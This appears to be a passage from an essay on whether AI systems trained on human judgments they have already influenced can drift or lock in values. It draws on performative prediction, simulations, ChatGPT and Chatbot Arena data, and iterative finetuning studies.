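Hardt describes a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose people would watch a video for 2 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds 0.8 minutes through promotion. Each retraining then turns the old prediction f into 2 + 0.8f. Starting from 0, the predictions rise to 2, 3.6 and 4.88, approaching 10. Starting from 50, they fall toward 10. The platform's first guess therefore doesn't affect where the predictions settle. A video with half the merit settles at 5, so the better video still ends up with the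 higher prediction.

Problems arise if promotion helps some videos more than others. A sensational video might be worth only 1.5 minutes on its merits but gain 0.9 minutes for each minute predicted. Its prediction would settle at 15 minutes, overtaking the better video's. Developers can limit this with regularization, here a penalty on large predictions during training. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 1.6, the better video settles at 2.5 minutes and the sensational one at about 2.1, which restores the right order. Hardt proves that when a model's influence is positive and equally strong everywhere, a large enough penalty makes retraining converge toward the merits, however strong that influence is.

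A company could also measure its influence from three successive versions. In the first sequence above, the prediction rises by 2 and then by 1.6, and dividing the second increase by the first gives the 0.8. This works only if nothing else changes between versions.

Hardt's result supports the sceptic if people's judgments include something that AI does not influence. Pain and a parent's wish for a child to be safe are good candidates. It is less clear that people's idea of privacy has any such fixed part. Hardt assumes a stable signal exists but does not try to show that there is one for values.

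Repeated retraining can also converge on a model that serves people less well than another would have. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the process reaches a model that stops changing when developers retrain it on the data it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines such a model as one that shapes the data so that its predictions look best in hindsight. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the same theory to repeated training on preference data, where the conditions that guarantee steady convergence may not hold.

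### Evidence that the loop operates

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* combines a mathematical model of the loop with a simulation and data from real conversations. In the model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. People take their own measurements and also consult the AI, which has learned from their estimates. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their estimates, so they count those estimates twice. The AI then learns from the result and repeats it to everyone.

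Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each of them, and λ₂ their trust in the AI. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, the echo of old opinions grows faster than the evidence from new measurements if both trust levels are even slightly above 0.1. Very large groups don't automatically cross this threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

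In this model, the problem is double counting. If people knew how much of the AI's answer came from them, they could subtract it, and the loop would continue without trapping them. Real users can't easily do this, because no company tells them how much of an answer reflects what people like them said last year.

In the simulation, a small language model played both 100 people, whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one end of the scale. But the researchers had instructed the simulated people to consult the authority and update their views, so the result shows little about how real people would behave.

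The real data came from 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users. The variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. But the main measure of variety turned downward after all three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. This is only early evidence of a feedback loop.

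Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both years, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters, identified by network address, became harsher over time, and harder questions did not explain the change.

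This is unusually direct evidence that people's standards for judging AI change as AI improves. The change made them less satisfied with existing models, so flattering raters may not be the main effect of the loop. In 2024, voters also showed no trend in how often they preferred the stronger model of a pair, which is reassuring because preference data often consists of such comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for changing standards by having people judge some unchanged models in every period. But their data concern the quality of answers, and people could become fussier about answers without changing their values.

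*PRISM-X* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. In 2023, its participants described how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share who used AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. This is evidence against rapid drift, though people may have agreed partly because the words were their own. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences for the opposite ones. Scoring models trained on such unreliable preferences still looked normal on standard measures, so a developer might not notice the problem either.

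Another experiment shows how hard it is to tell which way influence runs. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people preferred texts containing words that AI overuses, by 52.4% to 47.6%. AI may have given people this preference, or raters may have had it first and passed it on to AI. The preference disappeared in texts with the word "nuanced", perhaps because readers had learned to associate that word with chatbots.

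Influence could also grow as it passes from one model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and trained each generation on the previous one's output. When every generation started from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. With free-form documents, they grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When the researchers instead kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers, the traits often grew stronger with each round. That setup assumes that users always prefer the newest answers, though real people might not. Still, the results suggest that developers can limit amplification by starting again from an older model.

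### Circulation, audience ratings and clicks

Sceptics can reply that media have long learned from audiences they influenced. Newspapers printed more of what raised circulation, and television networks renewed programmes with high ratings. After ten years of watching quiz shows, viewers presumably judged new programmes partly by tastes they had acquired from those shows. Recommenders are a closer parallel because their software learns directly from people's clicks, so if training on influenced judgments is a difference in kind, that difference arose before chatbots. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values* uses recommenders as its example when it proposes studying human values and the systems that serve them as a single interacting system.

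Chatbot training automates more than audience ratings did. A rating told a network how many people had watched, and a producer then decided what to make next. A scoring model learns to imitate human raters and can score millions of answers that no person has read. If earlier assistants made raters too relaxed about privacy, the scoring model will learn this attitude and give high scores to the next assistant's answers when they reflect it. Meta used such models both to train its chat models and to evaluate them before release, although it added a second type of scoring model and tests on real users as checks.

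Unlike recommenders, which mostly learn what each user likes, chatbots have mostly learned from everyone's preferences together. If a chatbot influences one group's judgments, those judgments can therefore change the assistant that another group uses. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* warns that personalization would not solve this, because it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

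These differences threaten the safeguard of having an independent judge. A television producer in 1975 could reject a script for reasons that did not appear in the audience figures. AI developers can keep a similar safeguard by asking people who rarely use AI, or by comparing new answers with old records. They lose it if they rely entirely on scoring models that learned from users of the previous version. Critics could then point to a difference in kind from television, but it would result from how a company trains and tests its models, which the company could change.

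### Whether written principles escape the loop

Developers also use written principles and expert reviewers. If a company's principles forbid its assistant from repeating what it was told in confidence, the rule doesn't weaken just because raters now care less about privacy.

However, a fixed principle blocks only one direction of influence. In the two-variable example, it lowers b, because the model moves less toward people. The model can still influence its users, so they end up closer to whatever the developer wrote. This may be an improvement if the principle is good, but it gives the developer more control over people's values.

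Companies such as OpenAI revise their principles partly in response to what their users prefer, so these principles are part of the loop too, though they may change more slowly than ratings. Models also have to interpret the wording of these principles. A rule against invading someone's privacy will allow more if the model has learned from recent text in which people no longer call it an invasion when software reads their messages.

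Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone affected would negotiate. This helps because some of those standards are much older than AI, such as the expectation that secretaries and doctors keep confidences. The negotiation would also include friends who never signed up for the message-reading assistant and who may see its behaviour very differently from its users. But when people discuss what a good AI assistant should do, most will think of the assistants they already use.

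Expert reviewers have the same difficulty. A privacy lawyer who has dictated letters to an AI assistant for years may have become as relaxed about privacy as its other users. The lawyer's judgment is more useful if it rests on evidence others can check, such as court records of people harmed by leaks.

The developer also judges its own work. It writes the principles, hires the raters, chooses the tests and announces the results. Rossi's warning about powerful people who explain why they should have power applies here, but it would apply just as well if AI systems had no influence on the values they are trained on. A drug company that ran the only trials of its own drug would have the same conflict of interest, even if the drug didn't change anyone's idea of health.

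Outside testers can remove this conflict but may not remove the circularity. Even honest testers may repeat the company's mistake if they recruit people who have used the assistant for five years. To find out whether the second version is better, they could show its drafts to people who never used the first, including the friends whose messages the assistant read.
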